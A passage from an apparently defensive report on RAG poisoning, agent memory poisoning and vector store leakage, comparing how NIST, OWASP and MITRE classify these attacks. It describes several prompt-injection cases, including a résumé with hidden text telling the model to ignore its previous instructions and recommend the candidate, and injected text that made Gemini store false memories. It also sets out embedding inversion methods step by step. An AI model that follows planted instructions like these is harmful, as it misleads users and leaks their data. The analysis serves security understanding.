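*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the texts retrieved. If three good texts on refunds reliably reach the top five, the attacker can fill only two places and will probably fail. A shop with a single page on refunds is much more exposed. The paper also proposes CorruptRAG, an attack meant to be more practical. Vassilev and colleagues cite another attack, Phantom, that needs only one planted document.

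How documents are prepared also affects whether poisoning succeeds. According to *Confundo* (2026), earlier attacks work only when the intake software leaves the planted text whole, for example because the document is short. The software splits longer documents into chunks, and this chunking can separate the text that attracts the search from the text that misleads the model. But Vassilev and colleagues describe Neural Exec, a method for generating injected instructions that can survive both chunking and filtering.

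Some applications add a reranker, a second model that compares the question with each candidate text more carefully and reorders the candidates. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that existing attacks work well against plain RAG but much less well with a reranker. Many of those attacks copy the question into the planted text, which easily scores well on a coarse similarity measure but works less well against a reranker trained on genuine documents from the same field. The paper also considers an attacker who knows which reranker the application uses, which is plausible because many rerankers are small and public.

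*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) raises a related problem with how researchers had measured attacks. Earlier tests often fixed the list of retrieved documents in advance, edited one and passed the list straight to the model, without checking whether the edited document would still be retrieved. The paper restores the missing stages one at a time, first adding the reranker and then repeating the search with the edited document in the index. It also tests a set-up in which a reranker sorts ten documents and passes on only the top five. The attacked document starts in tenth place, so it can't influence the model's answer unless the reranker moves it into the top five.

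*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested five newer models on 15 attack scenarios each. The attacks succeeded in seven scenarios (46.7%) against GPT-5.3, nine (60%) against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fourteen (93.3%) against Llama 4. With so few scenarios, the two-attack gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude is less clear than the gap between either model and Llama 4. The kind of damage also varied, with Claude breaking safety rules in one scenario and Llama 4 in fourteen.

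The document collection made at least as much difference as the model. The attack in *Semantic Chameleon* works only if the planted documents are retrieved together. On a collection of security questions, this happened 44.4% of the time and 66.7% of attacks were stealthy, but only 11.1% met both conditions and succeeded. That is the smallest overlap the two figures allow, so most of the attacks that reached the model were not stealthy. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the documents were always retrieved together but were never stealthy. In a further test, combining vector search with another search method cut the rate at which the documents were retrieved together from 38% to zero.

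The published success rates therefore can't be carried over to a company's own application. PoisonedRAG's 97% is a reasonable figure for a plain pipeline when the attacker knows the question, but the attacks are improving. A company with a more elaborate pipeline would have to test its own set-up.

### Where each framework files the attack

Vassilev and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG as their first example of "knowledge base poisoning". They class the attack as indirect prompt injection rather than data poisoning because they sort attacks partly by what the attacker can control. Data poisoning requires training data control, the power to insert or change training samples. Someone who plants text in a retrieval store has only resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that the model will read at run time, which is what indirect prompt injection requires.

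Poisoning of a retrieval store could fall under at least three entries in OWASP's 2025 list. The poisoning entry, LLM04:2025, covers "embedding data", and two of its attack scenarios mention prompt injection as a way to insert misleading data. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025) lists data poisoning as one of five risks and says it may be unintentional or come from insiders, prompts, data seeding or unverified suppliers. The prompt injection entry, LLM01:2025, includes a scenario in which an attacker alters a document in a RAG application's repository.

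OWASP's poisoning entry recommends keeping user-supplied information in a vector database, so that a developer can correct it without retraining the model. This makes bad data easier to remove, but it also allows planted text to take effect immediately, which puts the advice in tension with the vector entry.

In the 2026 edition, three entries probably still apply to a poisoned retrieval store. Invicti reports that the scope of the vector entry is unchanged and that the prompt injection entry now covers injections that persist in memory. It adds that an injection written to a RAG store affects every later interaction that reads from that store. HackerDNA's summary puts retrieval augmentation under the poisoning entry.

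MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* is the most specific category. It covers false information, malicious instructions and fake RAG entries, so an analyst can use it without deciding which of these a document contains. MITRE lists related steps as separate techniques, including *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* (AML.T0064) for finding out what a system indexes and *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* (AML.T0068) for hiding text from human readers. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099) covers content planted where an agent's tools will fetch it. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, lists RAG Poisoning under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold in a system. This placement emphasizes how long the planted text lasts, which NIST's classification leaves out.

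OWASP's agentic list puts poisoned RAG data under ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning. The OWASP AI Exchange, in its chapter on development-time threats, states that training data usually exist only during development, but lists retrieved text as an exception and calls its use "in-context learning". Few machine-learning researchers would call retrieved text training data, but the classification implies that security teams should protect the document store much as they protect training data.

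### Poisoning or injection?

The argument for calling the attack poisoning goes like this:

1. Poisoning is tampering with data so that a system that relies on them misbehaves.
2. A RAG application relies on its store for the content of its answers.
3. A planted text corrupts the store, and it goes on misleading people whose questions retrieve it until someone removes it.
4. Planting the text is therefore poisoning.

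The argument for injection starts from a narrower definition:

1. Poisoning is tampering with what a model learns in training.
2. A model learns nothing lasting from a retrieved text. Its parameters don't change, and if someone deletes the text, the next answer is free of it.
3. The text acts at run time, through third-party content that the model reads.
4. Influencing a model that way is indirect prompt injection.

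Most of the disagreement comes from the first premise in each list, which defines what is under attack. Tampering with the store counts as poisoning the target if the target is the whole application, which includes the store, but not if it is the model alone. Experiments can't show which definition is correct, though they can show which is more useful for choosing a remedy.

The argument for classifying planted text as poisoning applies even if the text says only "Refunds take a year" and contains no instructions. The last step of the argument for classifying it as injection is harder to apply. Vassilev and colleagues attribute prompt injection to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, which lets an attacker pass off one as the other. But a model that could separate the two perfectly would still tell customers that refunds take a year, because its job is to repeat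 facts from the store. Several of the remedies that NIST lists for indirect injection, such as filtering out instructions or telling the model to ignore them, would have no effect on this text.

The false passages in the PoisonedRAG experiment were texts of this kind, and they worked 57% to 100% of the time. Zou and colleagues distinguished their attack from prompt injection because it plants false knowledge instead of instructions, and from data poisoning because it leaves the training data alone. They called it "knowledge corruption". Salesforce, which has tested false documents on two open models from OpenAI, calls it "well poisoning".

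NIST's scheme can be defended on the grounds that its categories follow from the attacker's capabilities, and that planting a false statement takes the same capability as planting an instruction. But the scheme doesn't help an engineer who looks up "prompt injection", installs a filter for hidden commands and assumes that the store is safe, because such a filter can miss false statements.

If an assistant reads a web page once, follows an instruction hidden there and keeps no copy, no data in the application stay corrupted. The third premise of the argument for "poisoning" then fails, and "injection" is clearly the better name. Both arguments apply to an instruction in a stored document.

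Deleting poisoned content may not solve the problem, so the second premise of the injection argument is also weak. In *False RAG Entry Injection* (AML.T0071), MITRE describes a fake document nested inside a real one. The model treats the fake as a separate search result, but the store has no separate record of it, so an administrator can't delete it directly. An agent may also have copied a planted claim into its own notes before anyone cleaned the store.

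It therefore seems best to record, for each incident, both whether the text persists and whether it contains an instruction, because the word "poisoning" or "injection" alone conveys only one of these. If the text persists, someone has to find every copy and check the answers it has already affected. If it contains an instruction, filters and limits on what the model can do may help.

### A résumé with hidden text

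In an example from OWASP's entry on vector weaknesses, a job applicant adds white text on a white background to a résumé, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and recommend the candidate. The hiring system stores the résumé, and the model follows the hidden text when someone later asks about the applicant's qualifications. OWASP titles this scenario "Data Poisoning", although its payload is a typical prompt injection. The prompt injection entry in the same edition also includes a résumé example, in which the malicious prompt is split into pieces.

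The table works the white-text résumé through the frameworks that classify attacks. The owners are an inference from the remedies.

| Framework | Category | Capability needed | Likely owner | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Indirect prompt injection | Control of a resource the model reads | Application developers | Filter instructions out of third-party text |
| OWASP LLM01:2025 | Prompt injection | Submitting a document | Application developers | Separate and label external content |
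| OWASP LLM04:2025 | Data poisoning, if the résumé counts as embedding data | Submitting a document | Data team | Track and verify where data come from |
| OWASP LLM08:2025 | Data poisoning, as a vector and embedding weakness | Submitting a document | Team that runs the intake software | Detect hidden text and validate each document before storing it |
| MITRE ATLAS | *RAG Poisoning*, with *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* for the white text | Placing a document where the system indexes it | Security analysts | None linked to *RAG Poisoning* in PromptRiskDB's copy |
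| OWASP ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning, if an agent does the screening | Getting text into the agent's context or memory | Team that runs the agent | Validate content before the agent stores it |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Retrieved data that need protection at run time | Getting text into the repository | Data engineers | Protect the repository as well as the training data |

The remedy for ASI06 comes from *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI. Judging by its title, DSGAI04 in OWASP's data security guide would also cover the résumé.

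The capability an attacker needs is nearly the same in every row. Anyone who can apply for the job can carry out the attack, so access controls on the database would not stop it. The remedies differ and apply at different times. Checking for hidden text happens before the résumé enters the store, while separating instructions from data happens when the model reads it. A company that assigned the problem to one team based on its label could easily miss the remedy that falls to another team.

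An applicant could also falsely claim, in ordinary black type, to have managed a hospital for ten years. The applicant planted the claim deliberately, and the model may repeat it. Read literally, MITRE's phrase "false or misleading information" would make this RAG poisoning, although people lied on job applications long before LLMs existed. White text is different because the software reads it but a human looking at the same page would not see it. That difference seems a sensible place to draw the line for résumés, but it doesn't work everywhere. The false refund sentence in the shop's store is an attack even though it would mislead a human reader too.

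### Propaganda written for chatbots

Outsiders can also plant false content on the open web for chatbots to find. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages but attract few human readers. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that they might be intended for AI systems. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

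In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, assuming the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of the 450 responses and rejected them in just under half. Fifty-six responses linked to articles on the network's sites.

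Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. The references clustered around questions that reputable outlets had barely covered. The team blamed these gaps, known as data voids, more than successful manipulation of the models.

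Part of the difference comes from the questions. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the false claim or asked for help in spreading it, so its figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see, though it may better indicate what a propagandist could get. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found that chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in about a quarter of responses to malicious questions and just over a tenth of responses to neutral ones.

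The data-void explanation also fits the finding that planted texts need to outnumber correct ones. A claim about a little-known village may have twenty Pravda articles supporting it and no rebuttal for a search to retrieve. A data void doesn't rule out an attack, because a publisher can exploit the gap on purpose, and the network's huge output would be one way to do it.

The classification depends on how the text reached the model. Links in the responses show that some chatbots found the articles through live search. NIST would treat a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots this way as indirect prompt injection, and MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* would fit if the search index counts as data that a RAG system indexes. If a developer had collected the same articles for training, NIST and MITRE would both call it data poisoning. Neither audit could examine the training data, so the training route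 remains unproven. OWASP's DSGAI21, on disinformation through data poisoning, appears to cover both routes.

The usual test of integrity works poorly here, as it did for artists who alter their own pictures, because the network's owners publish on their own sites and so make no unauthorised change to anyone's data. Commercial versions of the tactic raise the same difficulty. SecurityWeek describes planted information that makes an agent more likely to recommend a certain supplier, and warns that conventional security tools may not flag it as malicious. The frameworks largely leave readers to decide where search engine marketing ends and an attack begins.

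### Entries in an agent's memory

An assistant that keeps notes between sessions often writes them itself. MITRE explains that because a user can create a memory by asking for one in conversation, injected text can trigger one too. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with Google's Gemini. Hidden instructions in a document that the user asked Gemini to summarise led it to save false facts about the user to its long-term memory. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give this attack as their example of ASI06.

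Agent memory can be easier to exploit than a document store. If the application adds its stored notes to every prompt, a poisoned note always reaches the model and only has to influence it, so the attacker doesn't need to guess what the user will ask next.

A co-lead of ASI06 describes a case of this kind in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). Researchers at Cisco found a weakness in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which they named MemoryTrap. A developer copied a software project and asked the agent for help. The agent offered to install missing packages, and the developer agreed. Malicious content from the project then reached the agent's lasting memory and its global settings for hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. This content could affect the agent's work on other projects, even after the computer restarted. Anthropic closed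 the reported path by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model treats as highly trusted.

MemoryTrap belongs in several categories. The project and its packages are a supply-chain problem, which OWASP's agentic list covers under ASI04. The altered notes and hooks would have remained even if the project had been deleted. The notes fall under ASI06 and, in MITRE ATLAS, under *Memory* (AML.T0080.000), a subdivision of *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. The hooks fit better under another ATLAS technique, *Modify AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0081).

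Companies have tried a milder form of the attack as marketing, to bias an assistant's later recommendations. Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning*, a vendor's account of research that Microsoft published in February 2026, reports 50 attempts involving 31 companies over 60 days. The figures don't measure how many assistants changed their advice. Because the people planting text may work for legitimate businesses, a security team looking only for criminals could overlook them.

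Persistence is a matter of degree, and memory falls somewhere in the middle:

| Where the text sits | How long it lasts | Whom it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| A page the model reads once | One task, if the application keeps no copy | The person who asked |
| A chat thread | The life of the thread | Everyone in the thread |
| An agent's memory | Until someone deletes the entry | Usually one user, across sessions |
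| A shared document store | Until someone removes every copy | Anyone whose question retrieves it |
| The model's parameters | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Everyone who uses the model |

MITRE's *Thread* technique (AML.T0080.001) is an example of the second row. If an agent takes part in a group Slack channel, one person's malicious message can affect how it later responds to the others. PointGuard AI describes two ways poisoned memory can build up or spread. Many small false entries can gradually shift what an agent has stored, or cooperating agents can pass contaminated notes to one another. In the second case, an entry in one user's memory could affect far more people than the table indicates.

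NIST's 2025 taxonomy mentions memory only as a feature that agents may have and has no category for it, so indirect prompt injection is again the nearest label when the attack arrives through content the agent reads. OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications treats a persistent poisoned memory entry as prompt injection, according to Invicti, while its agentic list calls it poisoning. Both lists can easily apply to the same assistant, so a company that reports incidents against both should link the two records to avoid counting one poisoned note as two attacks.

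## Leakage and access weaknesses in embeddings and vector stores

Even if every text in a document store is genuine, the application may show those texts to the wrong people. OWASP covers both this problem and planted documents under Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08:2025, now LLM09:2026 with the same scope).

### The five risks in OWASP's entry

The entry lists five risks, and only some of them involve an attacker.

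| Risk | What happens | Attack or quality fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access and data leakage | The model retrieves and discloses personal or proprietary data because access controls are missing or wrong | Either an attack or a mistake |
| Cross-context leaks and knowledge conflict | One group's data reach another through a shared store, or sources contradict each other | The leak can be an attack or a mistake; the conflict is a quality fault |
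| Embedding inversion | Someone recovers the source text from its embedding | Attack |
| Data poisoning | Bad text enters the store and changes the answers | Attack, though OWASP includes accidents |
| Behaviour alteration | Retrieved text changes the model's manner, for example by making it less empathetic | Quality fault |

The second risk combines leaks of confidential information with conflicts between sources, two problems that have little in common. If a shop's vector store holds both an old page offering refunds within 30 days and a current one offering them within 14, the assistant may give the wrong figure without revealing anything confidential. OWASP also counts it as a conflict when a model uses older information from its training instead of newer retrieved text.

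Behaviour alteration is even less of a security problem, because it can happen without an attack. In OWASP's example, a user feels overwhelmed by student debt. The original model acknowledges the stress and mentions income-based repayment plans. With retrieval added, it tells the user to pay the loan off quickly and cut unnecessary spending, which may be a worse answer.

OWASP's introduction to the entry attributes these weaknesses to "malicious actions (intentional or unintentional)", but an unintentional action can't be malicious in the usual sense of the word. A company that reports incidents under this entry would benefit from separately recording whether anyone attacked it.

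### How search crosses a permission boundary

In an ordinary file system, each document has a list of people who may open it. The software that fills a vector store usually runs under an account that can read every document, since it has to index them all, and it copies those lists only if a developer has programmed it to. When an employee asks a question, the application searches the store with its own broad rights. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

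Suppose a retailer's personnel and purchasing departments share one vector store, and the embedding model again produces only two numbers for each text. A buyer in purchasing asks, "What are we cutting this spring?", and the model converts the question to (4, 3).

| Document | Owner | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Four warehouse jobs will go in April" | Personnel | (15, 8) | 0.99 |
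| "We will stop stocking kettles in May" | Purchasing | (12, 5) | 0.97 |
| "Supplier prices rise in June" | Purchasing | (5, 12) | 0.86 |
| "Staff reviews take place in December" | Personnel | (0, 5) | 0.60 |

The application retrieves the best two matches, and the model tells the buyer about the kettles and the job losses. The buyer has done nothing wrong and may not realise that half the answer came from a confidential file. The search also worked correctly, since the similarity formula takes only the question and the document as inputs and gives the same result whoever asks. If the store had recorded each document's owner and the application had left out personnel's files, the buyer would have received the two purchasing documents.

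Keyword search can leak this way too, but similarity search makes accidental leaks more likely. The buyer's question and the sentence about warehouse jobs have no words in common, so a simple keyword search would probably have missed the sentence. A search for the best two matches also returns two documents however poor the matches are, unless the developer sets a minimum score. A buyer who asks about something purchasing has no files on will therefore tend to get other departments' documents.

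Permissions copied into a vector store need to be kept up to date, because they change. If a manager moves from personnel to purchasing and the store still has the old permissions, the manager can keep reading the personnel department's files through the assistant after losing access to the original files.

The same missing filter can do more harm when a software supplier keeps several customers' documents in one store, because cross-tenant leakage could expose a company's plans to a competitor.

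A vector store can also reveal confidential information without showing any documents. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, gives the example of an investment bank that has indexed its internal files. Someone who can query the store embeds a guess such as "Company A to acquire Company B" and checks how many documents are similar to it. An unusual number of close matches suggests the bank is working on the deal. This is a form of membership inference, finding out whether particular information is in a dataset. Hiding the text of the results would not prevent this attack if the application still showed the number of matches or their similarity scores.

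### Turning an embedding back into text

Companies have often treated embeddings as safe to store or share because they look like meaningless lists of numbers. The two-number embeddings in these examples would reveal very little, because countless sentences could share the same pair, but a real embedding can hold far more information. A text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains at most 32 × log₂(50,000), or about 500 bits of information, while an embedding of 768 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, takes up 24,576 bits. The embedding is therefore large enough to hold the text, though this doesn't prove that it does.

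Recovering the text is a search problem. If φ is the embedding model and e is the stolen embedding, the attacker looks for the text x that maximises

cosine similarity between φ(x) and e

Trying every possible text would take far too long, so vec2text, introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023), guesses the text behind an embedding and then corrects the guess.

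1. The attacker sends a large number of ordinary texts to the embedding model and keeps each text with its embedding.
2. The attacker trains a language model on these pairs to predict a text from its embedding. Given the stolen embedding, this model produces a first guess.
3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding.
4. A second trained model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected guess. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the embeddings match or stop getting closer.

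In one of the team's examples, the source was a sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had the artist's name and country right but the birth date and town wrong, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The fourth guess matched the original exactly.

For short Wikipedia passages, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised exact recovery to 41%, and keeping several candidate corrections at each round raised it to 92%. The table shows results for the Wikipedia and web passages using the most thorough search. GTR is a public embedding model from Google, and the OpenAI model is text-embedding-ada-002.

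| Texts | Embedding model | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GTR | 32 tokens | 92% |
| Web passages | OpenAI | About 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Web passages | OpenAI | About 81 tokens | 8% |
| Clinical notes | GTR | 32 tokens | 26% |

An attacker may not need to recover a text exactly. The team recovered the patient's full name from 89% of the clinical notes, although it reproduced only about a quarter of the notes word for word. The names were fictitious ones that other researchers had inserted into anonymised records. In one note the method garbled a surname but recovered the detail that an infant was still on a breathing tube.

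Text length is the main limit on the attack. On texts of about 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) from unfamiliar collections, reconstructions scored 52 to 65 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals, and Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer. A paragraph in a company's store can easily exceed that length. Chat messages, search queries and contact details are often shorter, so a store of those is more exposed to this method than a store of long reports.

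A later reproduction study, *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), replicated the key results with only minor discrepancies. It also identifies the method's sensitivity to text length as a limitation.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied vec2text to newer commercial models. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, about a sentence, and allowed at most five rounds of correction with one candidate at a time. When checking for a match, they ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces.

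| Embedding model | Health-related prompts recovered | General prompts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health prompts were questions about medical topics, not patient records, and many may have followed stock patterns that are easy to guess. The ranking is also a poor basis for choosing an embedding model, because the recovery rate evidently depends on the attack as well as the model. GTR was the easier model to invert in 2023 and the hardest here, after a different training run and a much lighter search. Still, half of the health prompts is a high recovery rate for a light search, and training the attack on OpenAI's model took only about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

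### What an attacker must hold

An attacker must obtain an embedding before inverting it. A person who only chats with an assistant normally sees only text. Someone who copies the whole vector store often has no need for inversion, because many stores keep the text of each chunk beside its embedding.

Inversion matters when embeddings are sent or stored without their text. Morris and colleagues considered hosted databases whose customers send only embeddings and keep the documents on their own systems. Elaasar and Lopes point to companies that store embeddings instead of text to reduce the personal data they hold. Likewise, a shop that deletes a customer's complaint but leaves its embedding in the vector store may still hold a recoverable copy.

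Most of the methods also require access to the embedding model. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes the usual assumption as an attacker who has both the embeddings and the model. The model may be easy to obtain, because many applications use one of a few public or commercial models. An attacker can then generate training pairs cheaply. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding five million passages cost about $35 at 2023 prices.

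An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a system uses may be able to identify it. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) send queries to a search system and compare the documents it returns with those each candidate model would return. They measure the overlap as the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. If the system returns documents A, B and C while a candidate returns A, B and D, the overlap is 2/4, and the attacker can eliminate that candidate. Bare instructions and strings of random letters can be useful queries because different models match them to different documents. The method needs a list of candidates that includes the right model. It also needs a document collection that the attacker can search, such as Wikipedia, which a store of private documents would not be.

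Raelijohn and colleagues also compare what various inversion attacks require, and conclude that all of them need either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings. That holds for the attacks they list, but *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method built to work without either.

Vec2vec relies on similarities in how different models arrange texts. Two models may give a sentence about refunds different numbers, but both will place it near sentences about payment and far from sentences about football. With enough embeddings from the unknown model, software can learn to translate them into the embedding space of a model the attacker has. The training rewards translations that resemble the second model's own embeddings, preserve the distances between texts, and return to the original embeddings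 when translated back. The attacker can then apply an ordinary inversion method to the translated embeddings.

For the best pairs of models, this revealed some information from 80% of emails and 67% of tweets. The email test used only 50 messages from the energy company Enron, and another language model judged whether each reconstruction gave anything away. The reconstructions were rough; for example, the method turned an email stating that an expense report was ready for approval into a phrase about an upcoming expense statement. In a test on medical records, the method's ten highest-ranked diseases included at least one correct disease for 9% to 90% of records, depending on the pair of models.

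Vec2vec also needs many embeddings. In one test, with a million embeddings from the unknown model for training, translation put the correct match first among 8,192 candidates 92% of the time. That fell to 81% with 50,000 embeddings and 1% with 10,000. A thief who took a small firm's few thousand embeddings probably couldn't translate them usefully with vec2vec, but could use the other methods if they knew which model produced them.

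| Method | What the attacker needs besides the target embedding | What the attacker can do without |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text (2023) | Queries to the embedding model; time to train the attack | Leaked documents |
| TEIA (2024) | A small leaked set of texts with their embeddings | Queries to the embedding model |
| ZSinvert (2025) and Zero2Text (2026) | Queries to the embedding model | Training the attack in advance; leaked documents |
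| vec2vec (2025) | Tens of thousands of embeddings from the same model; a different embedding model | The original embedding model; leaked documents |

The newer methods have mostly reduced what an attacker needs, and have done less to show that long documents are recoverable. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, presents an attack that doesn't need training data from the victim's field. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a method that reconstructs text without sending each guess back through the embedding model. This could save an attacker from making a suspicious number of queries, although someone still has to train the system beforehand.

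Attackers with weaker access tend to reconstruct less accurate text. Raelijohn and colleagues quote a result for TEIA on OpenAI embeddings in which the reconstruction's overlap with the original was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a rough reconstruction would be almost useless to an attacker looking for a company's exact contract terms, but it may be enough for one who wants to know which customers have written about an illness.

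### Exposures in 2025 and 2026

The well-documented flaws of the past two years have been simpler than inversion. In November 2025 the maintainers of Milvus, a widely used open-source vector database, disclosed a critical flaw (CVE-2025-64513). Anyone who could reach the Milvus proxy over the network could skip the login and act as an administrator, with the ability to read, change or delete everything in the database. The maintainers released fixed versions, but each organisation running its own copy had to install one.

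EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's email and files. The attacker only had to send the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email along with confidential material and put that material into a web address that the user's software opened automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that it had affected no customers. Copilot retrieved only items that the user was allowed to read, so a correct permission check on the store would not have stopped the attack.

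In early 2026 Microsoft found that Copilot was summarising emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite confidentiality labels that should have excluded them. The company said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. By that account, Copilot failed to apply a data-handling policy but did not leak information from one user to another.

All three incidents fit under OWASP's vector entry if it is read broadly, but they have different causes. Milvus had a broken login, Copilot followed instructions in an untrusted email, and a separate coding error made Copilot ignore a label. None of the incidents required recovering text from an embedding, but they are weak evidence of how often inversion happens, because a thief can invert copied embeddings on a private computer, where the victim has no logs to inspect.

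### How other frameworks divide the risks

OWASP's data security guide divides the topics in the vector entry among several narrower entries. Vector Store Platform Data Security (DSGAI13) appears to cover the database itself, including its logins and network settings. Cross-Context & Multi-User Conversation Bleed (DSGAI11) covers information that reaches the wrong user through a shared assistant. Embedding inversion and the investment bank example fit most naturally under Inference & Data Reconstruction (DSGAI18). The guide has no obvious entry for a model that becomes less empathetic, which is reasonable given its focus on data security.

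NIST's 2025 taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) has no category for vector stores. It classifies extracting text from a RAG application's database as information extraction, along with extracting training data and hidden prompts. The grouping makes sense because an attacker who gets a model to repeat confidential text uses much the same technique wherever the text came from.

The taxonomy's index doesn't name embedding inversion. Its closest entry, data reconstruction, covers recovering training data from a trained model. Embedding inversion also reconstructs data, but it does so from stored embeddings, and the original text may never have been used for training.

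MITRE ATLAS doesn't appear to name embedding inversion either. *Invert AI Model* (AML.T0024.001) sounds similar but again concerns training data, which the attacker infers by querying a model. *RAG Databases* covers an attacker who extracts documents from a store by prompting the service. Neither technique covers an attacker who already has the embeddings and inverts them offline.

The table compares the frameworks on five events. The DSGAI matches rest on the titles of the entries.

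| Event | OWASP LLM08:2025 | Closest DSGAI entry | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer sees a personnel file by accident | Cross-context leak | DSGAI11 | Out of scope, with no adversary | Out of scope, with no adversary |
| An outsider prompts the assistant to reveal stored documents | Unauthorised access | DSGAI01, Sensitive Data Leakage | Information extraction | *RAG Databases* |
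| An intruder copies a database that has no working login | Unauthorised access | DSGAI13 | No specific entry | General intrusion and collection techniques |
| A thief turns stolen embeddings into text | Embedding inversion | DSGAI18 | Not named; closest to data reconstruction | Not named; closest to *Invert AI Model* |
| Retrieval makes the assistant less empathetic | Behaviour alteration | No clear match | Out of scope | Out of scope |

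An analyst who relies on NIST or MITRE could overlook the buyer's accidental discovery, which is the most ordinary event in the table, and the event most specific to embeddings. OWASP's vector entry covers all five events, but an incident count based on it would not distinguish a security problem from a chatbot that lacks empathy.

### Does the vector store need its own category?

OWASP added the vector entry to the 2025 edition of its list because people had asked for guidance on securing RAG, according to the edition's introduction as quoted by IronCore Labs, a company that sells encryption for vector data. This practical reason doesn't settle whether the risks differ in kind from older ones.

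The case for a separate category rests on two properties of embeddings and similarity search. Embeddings look meaningless but reveal much of their source, so an engineer who would never email a customer's medical history might send its embedding to a supplier. Similarity search also ranks documents regardless of who is searching. An engineer following a general rule to "control access" might not realize that indexing removed the documents' permissions and that someone has to restore them.

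SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026) uses almost the same example as the two departments, but calls it essentially "an access control failure". Ordinary databases also ignore permissions unless a developer adds them to the query. Data can leak between customers without a vector store, too. In June 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, found that a flaw in its connector for AI tools had exposed some customers' data to users at other companies. On this view, embedding inversion is simply disclosure. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the original text, and a company that did so would have little need for a separate entry.

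Supporters of the category can reply that companies won't protect embeddings that carefully until someone tells them to. Critics can answer that a warning inside the existing disclosure entry would have the same effect, and that overlapping entries make a list harder to use. The 2026 edition has created another overlap. Invicti reports that Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08:2026) now covers retrieved policy text that the user isn't supposed to see, so a leaked internal policy could fall under that entry, the vector entry or Sensitive Information Disclosure.

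Replacing the vector store with a keyword index would completely remove only one of OWASP's risks, embedding inversion. An intruder could still break in, and one department could still read another's files, though the buyer's question would probably not have retrieved the file about job losses. Outsiders could still plant documents, sources could still contradict each other, and retrieved text could still change the model's tone.

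The test suggests that inversion is the only risk in the entry that needs its own category, yet neither NIST nor MITRE names it. FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store* points to a sensible boundary for that category. The FINOS title mentions only vector stores, but the summary extends the risk to all derived data, including prompt logs and caches. A category for data that people can turn back into confidential text would still make sense if developers replaced vector stores with something else.

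The rest of OWASP's entry is more useful as a checklist for a team building a RAG application. Such a team has to deal with permissions, planted documents and contradictory sources at the same time, and probably doesn't care whether they belong to one category or four. The narrower DSGAI entries are better for a company that counts incidents or assigns responsibility for them, because it has to distinguish the categories.

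## Mapping data risks with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Attack taxonomies and ranked lists describe threats such as poisoned documents and inverted embeddings, but they don't identify which of a company's own files are at risk. To find out, the company has to record where the data in its systems come from, who can change them and who can see them. This work falls under Map, one of the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which covers identifying a system's context, parts, data sources and possible harms before measuring and treating the risks. Map's subcategories don't mention data poisoning or vector stores, so a company has to work out how they apply.

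### The four functions

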